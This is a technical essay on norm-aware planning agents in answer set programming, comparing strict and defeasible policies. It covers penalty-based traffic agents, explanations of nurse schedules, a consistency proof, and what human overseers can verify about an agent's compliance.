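A translator written in Python turns the policy into an ASP program. At each step I, the program determines which rules apply and derives add_penalty(R,P,I) for each one that the agent breaks, whether by doing something forbidden or by omitting a duty. It also assigns a time to each action: 5 units for driving faster than 55 mph, 10 for 36 to 55 mph, 15 for slower driving and 2 for stopping. Two weak constraints then choose the plan. In non-emergency mode, they amount to

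```
:~ add_penalty(R,P,I). [P@2,R,I]
:~ add_time(T,I). [T@1,I]
```

so the car avoids penalties first and saves time second. In emergency mode, the two levels are swapped.

Non-emergency mode acts like a set of defeasible policies with a penalty for each violation. If a compliant plan exists, its total penalty is zero, so no plan that breaks a penalized rule can beat it. Emergency mode can break rules even when a compliant plan exists. On a trip from location 6 to location 10, a compliant plan takes 67 time units. The emergency agent takes 30 by driving the wrong way past a "Do not enter" sign and speeding on all four road segments, for a total penalty of 15 points.

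### From location 6 to location 1

Tummala and Inclezan use another trip to show what a Risky agent overlooks. Three of its possible plans from location 6 to location 1 have four actions each, so it treats them as equally good. The penalties in their policy separate them, assuming that the car keeps to the speed limit wherever they don't mention its speed:

| Plan | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
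| Through 5, 4 and 3 | Doesn't stop for pedestrians; may run a red light | 3, or 6 if the light is red |
| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last segment at 65 mph | Enters a "Do not enter" road; drives 20 mph over the limit | 6 |
| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last segment at 45 mph | Enters a "Do not enter" road | 3 |

Slowing down on the last segment saves 3 points but takes 5 more time units, so a non-emergency agent would prefer 45 mph and an emergency agent would prefer 65 mph.

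If the light is green, driving past the pedestrians incurs the same penalty as entering the wrong road. A scale from 1 to 3 can't express how much worse it is to endanger the pedestrians. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise the penalty for endangering people, for example to 50 points, and add a constraint that discards every plan with such a penalty. This makes the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses strict policies, even in an emergency. For cases where every option harms somebody, they instead suggest a weak constraint on a third, higher level.

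The car may also have a plan without any penalty. If the pedestrians cross within one step and the light is then green, the car can stop at location 5 and continue. The stop takes 2 time units, and a non-emergency agent would choose this plan over all three in the table.

### What the experiments found

Tummala and Inclezan compared their penalty-based framework with the older one by Harders and Inclezan, running each scenario ten times. In the building with nine rooms, both frameworks found plans of the same length in all 14 scenarios. The penalty-based framework took less than half a second, while the older one took 2 to 4 seconds. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the difference to the percentages that the older framework has to compute.

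In the Traffic Norms domain, the version with penalties was slower, because it also searches for the best speed on each road segment:

| Average time in seconds | Older framework | With penalties | With penalties, improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios 1–10 (six possible speeds) | 0.6–1.8 | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Scenarios 11–13 (eleven possible speeds) | 0.6–1.2 | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 |

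The improved encoding ignores rules about actions that the car can't physically perform at the time.

The plans with penalties were better in ways that plan length doesn't measure. The older Normal agent sometimes drove at 5 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, because its speed didn't affect the number of actions. The new non-emergency agent stayed close to the limit. In a scenario with pedestrians crossing at location 5, the Risky agent reached its destination in two actions without stopping, while the new emergency agent stopped for the pedestrians and took three.

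Much of this improvement comes from the new information. The older framework had no measure of driving time and no rule that put people first, so the comparison doesn't show that points work better than another way of using the same information. Tummala and Inclezan also judged the plans' quality themselves.

In scenario 13, the shortest plan of the older Normal agent, which never breaks a rule, has nine actions. The new non-emergency agent's plan has six, although this agent should prefer any plan without penalties to one with them. Either the six-action plan breaks a rule when a compliant plan exists, or the two programs differ in their horizon or in their definition of compliance. The paper doesn't discuss this difference in length.

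### Where the numbers come from

Tummala and Inclezan expect domain experts and ethicists to set penalties together. No such experts set the penalties in their paper, which are only illustrative. The scale comes from an earlier research plan, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023), which provisionally proposed 1 to 3 points, corresponding to low, medium and high. The later paper still lists collaboration with ethicists as future work.

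AOPL-P, as published, has no default penalty. The program derives add_penalty only if it finds a penalty for the broken rule, so if the designer forgets to assign one, the agent can break that rule without penalty. With cr-rules, a policy becomes strict if the designer forgets its cr-rule, so the agent may fail to reach its goal, but it won't break the policy unnoticed.

### Explaining the agent's choice

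Penalties can also help to explain what an agent did. Merhout and Inclezan start from the observation that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Their program, which they tested on a schedule for hospital nurses, answers in three steps:

1. The user selects a question from a template, such as why Zelda has February 3 off.
2. The program adds a constraint that forbids this assignment and runs the scheduler again.
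3. It lists the rules that the new schedule breaks, in English.

The new schedule incurs 3 points for breaking the rule that Zelda's first weekly day off should be a Saturday. The program reports that every possible schedule without this day off would violate the policies.

A question about another nurse, Howard, was harder. The solver couldn't find the best schedule in which he works the day shift on February 8, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni loses her preferred shift. The explanation was again that every possible schedule would violate policies, though others might violate different ones. But the solver hadn't finished searching, so a schedule without violations might still exist.

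Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said that each made sense on first reading, but three wanted more information about Zelda's case and five about Howard's. The survey did not compare them with any other kind of explanation.

The same method would suit defeasible policies. The test for whether the agent had to break p1 is to delete the cr-rule for p1 and run the planner again. The result would also explain why the agent broke p1. Either every plan within the horizon breaks it, or the program can show the user which other policies the alternative plan breaks.

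### Agents outside answer set programming

Many other agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent commits to plans for achieving its goals and often takes them from a library. The nu-BDI architecture, by Felipe Meneguzzi and colleagues, adds norms to this model. Tummala and Inclezan cite it as an example of work in which the agent uses a utility function to choose among existing plans. If all of those plans break a norm, the agent can't reach its goal without a violation, though a compliant plan that nobody has written may be possible. An answer set planner instead searches every combination of actions up to its horizon.

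Nir Oren and colleagues also proposed a utility-based method in 2011. In general, such methods weigh the value of a goal against the drawbacks of reaching it, including any penalty for breaking norms. Suppose a goal is worth 10. A compliant plan takes effort worth 6, while a plan that breaks a norm takes effort worth 1 and carries a penalty of 3. The plans have utilities of 4 and 6, so the agent breaks the norm even though it could comply. Now suppose the penalty is 12 and no compliant plan exists. The remaining plan has a utility of −3, so the agent gives up the goal. An agent with a defeasible policy would comply in the first case and break the norm in the second.

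In robotics, minimum-violation planning looks for a path that reaches the goal and breaks the given rules as little as possible, often taking into account how long each violation lasts and how important the rule is. For example, a car behind a parked lorry may have to cross a solid line to get past. If staying in its lane ranks above saving time, the car crosses the line only when it has no other way through, and returns to its lane as soon as it can. If the planner instead combines violations and travel time into a single score to minimize, the car may also cross the line to shorten a trip it could have completed in its own lane.

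## Strict or defeasible: what each choice costs

A strict policy can stop an agent from reaching its goal. For example, a car that must never cross a solid line waits behind a lorry parked in its lane until the lorry leaves. If the policy is defeasible, the car crosses the line and arrives, but its owner can no longer be certain that it will stay in its lane on every trip.

### Why a defeasible policy doesn't block a goal

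Suppose that a planning program without preferences has an answer set, so the agent can reach its goal. The designer now adds a defeasible policy p, made up of a constraint with the inhibitor "not can_violate(p)" and the cr-rule

```
r(p): can_violate(p) +← .
```

If the atom can_violate(p) appears nowhere else, the enlarged program has an answer set too. The proof uses Balduccini and Gelfond's abductive supports, the minimal sets of cr-rules that restore consistency:

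1. Take an answer set A of the old program and the set R of cr-rules that produced it. R may be empty.
2. Apply r(p) together with the rules in R. This adds the fact can_violate(p). No old rule mentions that atom, so the old rules still support exactly the literals in A.
3. The new constraint has no effect, because its inhibitor fails. A together with can_violate(p) is therefore an answer set when the agent applies R and r(p).
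4. So at least one set of cr-rules restores consistency. The program has finitely many cr-rules, so one of the sets that restore consistency is minimal, and it gives the enlarged program an answer set.

The argument holds whether "minimal" is defined by inclusion or by number. It also holds for a policy with a licence for each step, if step 2 applies all the licences, and for any number of policies added one after another.

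The policy can't make an impossible goal reachable either. If we delete can_violate(p) from an answer set of the enlarged program, what remains is an answer set of the old program under the old cr-rules. The policy can change which plans the agent finds, but not whether it finds one.

A single strict policy can rule out every plan that achieves the agent's goal. For example, if the agent wants both bulbs lit at once, a strict ban on having both switches closed leaves it with no plan.

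### Where the proof fails

If the licence has a condition, step 2 fails whenever the condition doesn't hold. This is why the agent without a big breakfast had no plan on a day with no time for lunch. If another rule uses the licence, step 3 can fail. The duty to report a violation used can_violate(p1) in a second constraint, which left the agent without a plan when the horizon was two steps.

Preferences also undermine step 2. The agent may not apply two cr-rules together when one ranks above the other, so it can't add r(p) to R if R contains a rule that ranks above or below r(p).

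Leaving the new licence out of the ranking isn't enough if the designer has ranked others. Take the Shuttle's two preferences again, the crossfeed above the OMS feed (xfeed over oms) and computer commands above repairs (ccs over rep), and suppose that only three plans exist:

| Plan | Licences before the new policy | Licences after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: OMS feed, using computer commands | oms, ccs | oms, ccs |
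| 2: Left tanks, after a repair | rep | rep, new |
| 3: Crossfeed, after a repair | xfeed, rep | xfeed, rep |

At first, plan 3 isn't minimal, because its licences include the one that plan 2 needs. Plan 1 is better than plan 2, so the planner returns plan 1. The designer then adds an unranked defeasible policy against drawing on the left tanks, which only plan 2 breaks. Plan 2 now needs a licence that plan 3 doesn't, so plan 3 becomes minimal. Plan 3 is better than plan 1 because of the crossfeed, but plan 1 is better than plans 2 and 3 because it avoids a repair. Every plan is now worse than another, so the planner returns nothing, even though plan 1 complies with the new policy. The proof therefore needs a program in which no cr-rule ranks above another.

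### What an overseer can rely on

Every answer set satisfies every constraint in the program. If the planning program contains the strict policy

```
← occurs(replace(batt),S).
```

then no plan it returns replaces the battery, whatever the goal and whatever other rules the program contains. An overseer can confirm this by reading one line.

With a defeasible policy, the overseer needs to know whether a compliant plan exists and whether the solver will find it. In general, that requires solving the planning problem for each new goal or state.

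Whoever sets the goal can therefore cause a violation. A user who wants both switches closed only has to ask for both bulbs to be lit at once. Someone who supplies facts can also cause a violation, without changing the goal. If sw2 is closed and the agent wants b1 lit, a false report that sw2 has jammed leads the agent to close sw1 as well.

A false belief can also make an agent break a strict policy, but only if the belief is about the policy's own condition. An agent with the policy "do not replace a good bulb" will replace a good one if somebody convinces it that the bulb is faulty. The policy on the battery has no condition, so no false report can make the agent break it. With a defeasible policy, the overseer has to worry about every fact that affects whether a compliant plan exists, including the state of each lock and switch.

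### Doing nothing

A prohibition on an action is a constraint whose body contains occurs(A,S). If the agent does nothing, the body is false at every step, so a plan without actions satisfies any number of these prohibitions. They therefore can't conflict with each other, though they can keep the agent from reaching its goal.

This doesn't hold for a prohibition on a state. If both switches are closed at the start and a strict policy forbids this, the program has no answer set for any goal, because doing nothing leaves the switches closed.

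Obligations can fail in the same way. Balduccini and Gelfond describe rules that make an agent react at once, such as "if you observe a spark coming from a switch, open it". Their printed rule makes the agent perform close(SW), the opposite of what the sentence asks. With the circuit's own action, the rule would be

```
occurs(flip(SW),S) ← obs(spark_from(SW),S), holds(closed(SW),S).
```

An agent that sees a spark must now act, and it may be unable to. A switch locks again after every flip, so a closed switch is normally locked when it sparks. The rule demands a flip at that step and the law about locked switches forbids it, which leaves the program without an answer set. The designer can allow time for unlocking:

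```
← obs(spark_from(SW),S), holds(closed(SW),S+2).
```

The agent can now unlock the switch at step S and flip it at step S+1. But if both switches spark and the agent can perform only one action per step, it again has no plan.

The traffic rules of Tummala and Inclezan have a similar weakness. One rule obliges the car to perform stop(L) when pedestrians are crossing at location L, and a constraint discards every plan that breaks it. A car that performs no action breaks this rule. The printed rule also doesn't require the car to be at L. Read literally, it leaves a car elsewhere without a plan, since the car can't stop at a place it hasn't reached. Their improved encoding, introduced for speed, removes this problem by applying a rule only when its action is physically possible.

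In *Normative KGP Agents*, Sadri, Stathis and Toni represent prohibitions and obligations differently. A prohibition becomes a note that the agent should avoid some action, which acts as a constraint. An obligation becomes one of the agent's goals, so the agent has to find a plan for it, and the plan takes time and money that other goals may need.

### When the model is wrong

Strict and defeasible policies respond differently to some errors in the agent's model:

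| Error | Strict policy | Defeasible policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits the only compliant plan | The agent has no plan | The agent breaks the policy needlessly |
| The model contains a compliant plan that can't work | The agent tries it, then may find that it has no plan | The agent tries it, then may break the policy |
| A fact in the policy's condition is wrong | The agent may break the policy unknowingly | The same |

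The errors in the top row also differ in how easily people notice them. People are likely to notice when an agent fails to reach its goal, but they may not notice when it succeeds by breaking a policy, unless the program records the violation.

### When the rules change

A strict policy holds whatever rules the designer adds later, because every answer set of the larger program must satisfy it. But each new strict policy may remove the last remaining plan for some goal.

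A defeasible policy can lose its effect when somebody adds another rule. When sw2 is closed and the agent wants b1 lit, policy p1 against having both switches closed makes it open sw2 first, if the horizon is long enough. Suppose that a cautious designer then forbids the agent to touch sw2:

```
← occurs(flip(sw2),S).
```

This removes the compliant plan, so the agent closes sw1 and breaks p1. The new prohibition was meant to make the agent more careful, but because of it the agent now leaves both switches closed. If p1 were strict, the agent would have no plan and the designer would discover the conflict.

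New rules can also contradict old ones. Sadri and colleagues' agents keep their existing obligations and prohibitions if an update would make the set contradictory. One conflicting rule doesn't leave an agent unable to act, but it blocks every other change in the same update.

### The cost of the search

A solver can abandon a partial plan, and every plan that extends it, as soon as the body of a plain constraint holds. Defeasible policies allow the same pruning while the solver looks for compliant plans, because the solver treats every policy as strict during that search. If CRModels2 finds an answer set at this stage, the licences to break policies have added little computation.

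If the planner finds no compliant plan, it has already done the work a strict policy would require and must then look for a sufficient set of licences. This may partly explain why the Shuttle planner was slow, since its policy against needless actions made violations unavoidable.

Weak constraints also add solving time, because the solver has to show that no better plan exists. In their traffic domain, Tummala and Inclezan report 3 to 16 rounds of optimization, compared with 2 to 6 for the older framework. The time also grows with the number of alternatives. When they raised the number of possible speeds from six to eight, the non-emergency agent's time rose from 3.9 to 10.0 seconds in one scenario, but only from 3.6 to 3.9 seconds in another with a shorter trip. Both frameworks optimize, so these figures don't show how much time a designer would save by making the same policies strict.

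### Enforcement and emergencies

Tummala and Inclezan write that most research on norm-aware agents deals with agents that always comply. Meyer and Inclezan's *APIA* illustrates the usual aim with a self-driving car, which should take its passengers to their destination while obeying the policies that apply.

Tummala and Inclezan argue against focusing only on compliance, because an agent may have to break certain rules to complete a rescue. They add that because people break rules, policymakers can use non-compliant agents to simulate human behaviour and find weaknesses in a policy. This second argument supports building such agents for simulations, but it doesn't support letting them break rules in the real world.

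The rescue argument supports breaking a rule when no compliant plan would succeed in time, but not an emergency mode that breaks rules to save time even when a compliant plan would be fast enough. Tummala and Inclezan sketch another mode that fits the argument better, in which the car must arrive within a time limit and chooses a plan with the lowest penalty among those that meet it. The trip to location 10 takes 67 time units without violations, so the car would break rules if the limit were 60 but not if it were 70. Their printed constraint misspells the predicate for total time, so a designer who copied it would get a car with no time limit.

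In Sadri and colleagues' model, the designer decides whether norms or personal goals prevail. Their example is John, who has £600 and plans to upgrade his computer by buying a new one for £500. He then gets a £150 parking fine. A "socially responsible" John drops the purchase, pays the fine and looks for a cheaper upgrade, such as a new hard disk. A "selfish" John respects his obligations only when they don't interfere with his goals and actions, so he buys the computer and leaves the fine unpaid.

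If John had a defeasible policy of paying fines, he would act like the responsible agent as long as some upgrade cost £450 or less, because he could then pay the fine and still reach his goal. If every upgrade cost more, he would leave the fine unpaid, while the responsible agent would give up the upgrade. The two camps disagree only about cases like the second, where the agent can't both comply and reach his goal.

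### A layered design for the circuit

One agent can have both kinds of policy. Tummala and Inclezan's car does, since its rules about pedestrians and school buses hold even in an emergency. For the circuit, a strict core can contain a restriction from one of Balduccini and Gelfond's examples, that the agent may not replace a bulb while it has power. Policy p1 again concerns the two switches, and p2 says that the agent should not replace the battery. Each has a single licence, to keep the program short:

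```
← occurs(replace(B),S), connected(SW,B), holds(closed(SW),S).

← holds(closed(sw1),S), holds(closed(sw2),S), not can_violate(p1).
← occurs(replace(batt),S), not can_violate(p2).
← not goal_achieved, not give_up.

r(p1): can_violate(p1) +← .
r(p2): can_violate(p2) +← .
r(g): give_up +← .

prefer(r(p2), r(g)).
prefer(r(g), r(p1)) ← not urgent.
prefer(r(p1), r(g)) ← urgent.
```

The first constraint is the strict core and has no inhibitor. The agent may replace the battery for any goal that requires it, but it may have both switches closed only for an urgent one. Only the operator can enter the fact "urgent". With a horizon long enough for each task, the results are:

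| Situation | Ordinary goal | Urgent goal |
|---|---|---|
| b1 wanted, everything works | The agent complies | The agent complies |
| b1 wanted, battery flat | It replaces the battery | It replaces the battery |
| Both bulbs wanted at once | It gives up | It closes both switches |
| Both bulbs wanted at once, battery flat | It gives up | It replaces the battery and closes both switches |
| b1 wanted but blown, sw1 stuck closed | It gives up | It gives up |

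In the fourth row, the agent can reach an urgent goal only by committing two violations. It may commit both because "urgent" does not rank r(p1) and r(p2) against each other. For an ordinary goal, r(p2) ranks above r(g) and r(g) above r(p1), so the agent cannot apply r(p1) and r(p2) together. This does no harm here, since the agent can still give up.

If doing nothing breaks no policy at the start, the program has an answer set for every goal. Applying r(g) alone restores consistency, so at least one candidate exists, and neither ranking contains a cycle that could eliminate every candidate. An overseer can also rely on p1 for ordinary goals without solving the planning problem, because giving up is always possible and is preferred to breaking p1, as long as the operator controls who can declare a goal urgent.

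The design fails if both switches are closed at the start. Every plan then needs r(p1), and for an ordinary goal the ranking forbids the agent from using r(g) or r(p2) as well. The control loop should therefore first give the agent the goal of opening one switch.

Van Nieuwenborgh and Vermeir use a similar structure when they translate cr-rules into an ordered program. They put the regular rules, which must always hold, in the strongest component and use weaker components to determine which cr-rules the agent applies.

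### Which norms belong in which layer

A norm should be strict if breaking it would be worse than failing to reach any goal the agent might receive. For example, replacing a powered bulb could injure somebody, and no ordinary reason for lighting a bulb outweighs that risk. The designer has to consider every goal somebody could set, including malicious ones, because only a strict policy holds regardless of the goal.

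A strict rule also does little harm when no goal requires breaking it. Balduccini and Gelfond forbid replacing a good bulb outright. Doing so would cause only minor damage, but it never helps to light anything, so the ban doesn't put any goal out of reach.

An agent can always obey a strict prohibition on an action by doing nothing. The prohibition's condition should depend on facts the agent can check for itself. A strict obligation needs more care, because the agent must be able to fulfil it in every state where it applies. If it can't in some states, the designer should add an exception for those states or make the obligation defeasible.

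A defeasible policy is suitable when some goals justify breaking a norm and only planning can show whether a violation is necessary, as with the Shuttle's crossfeed policy. If the designer can list the justified cases in advance, a rule with exceptions is better, because an overseer can check it without planning. The damage from a violation should also be repairable, since a wrong model or a short horizon can make the agent break the policy by mistake. If only a few goals justify a violation, the designer can rank giving up above violating the policy for all other goals, as with p1.

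A clash between two strict norms isn't by itself a reason to weaken either. Inclezan objects that Gelfond and Lobo's remedy in the colonel's case, allowing exceptions to both rules, doesn't scale to large policies and leaves the decision to the engineer, who may know less about the domain than the policy's author. The second objection also applies when an engineer makes a strict policy defeasible because it blocks a goal. The engineer can run the planner with the policy strict, record which goals become unreachable, and let the policy's author decide whether any of them justifies a violation.
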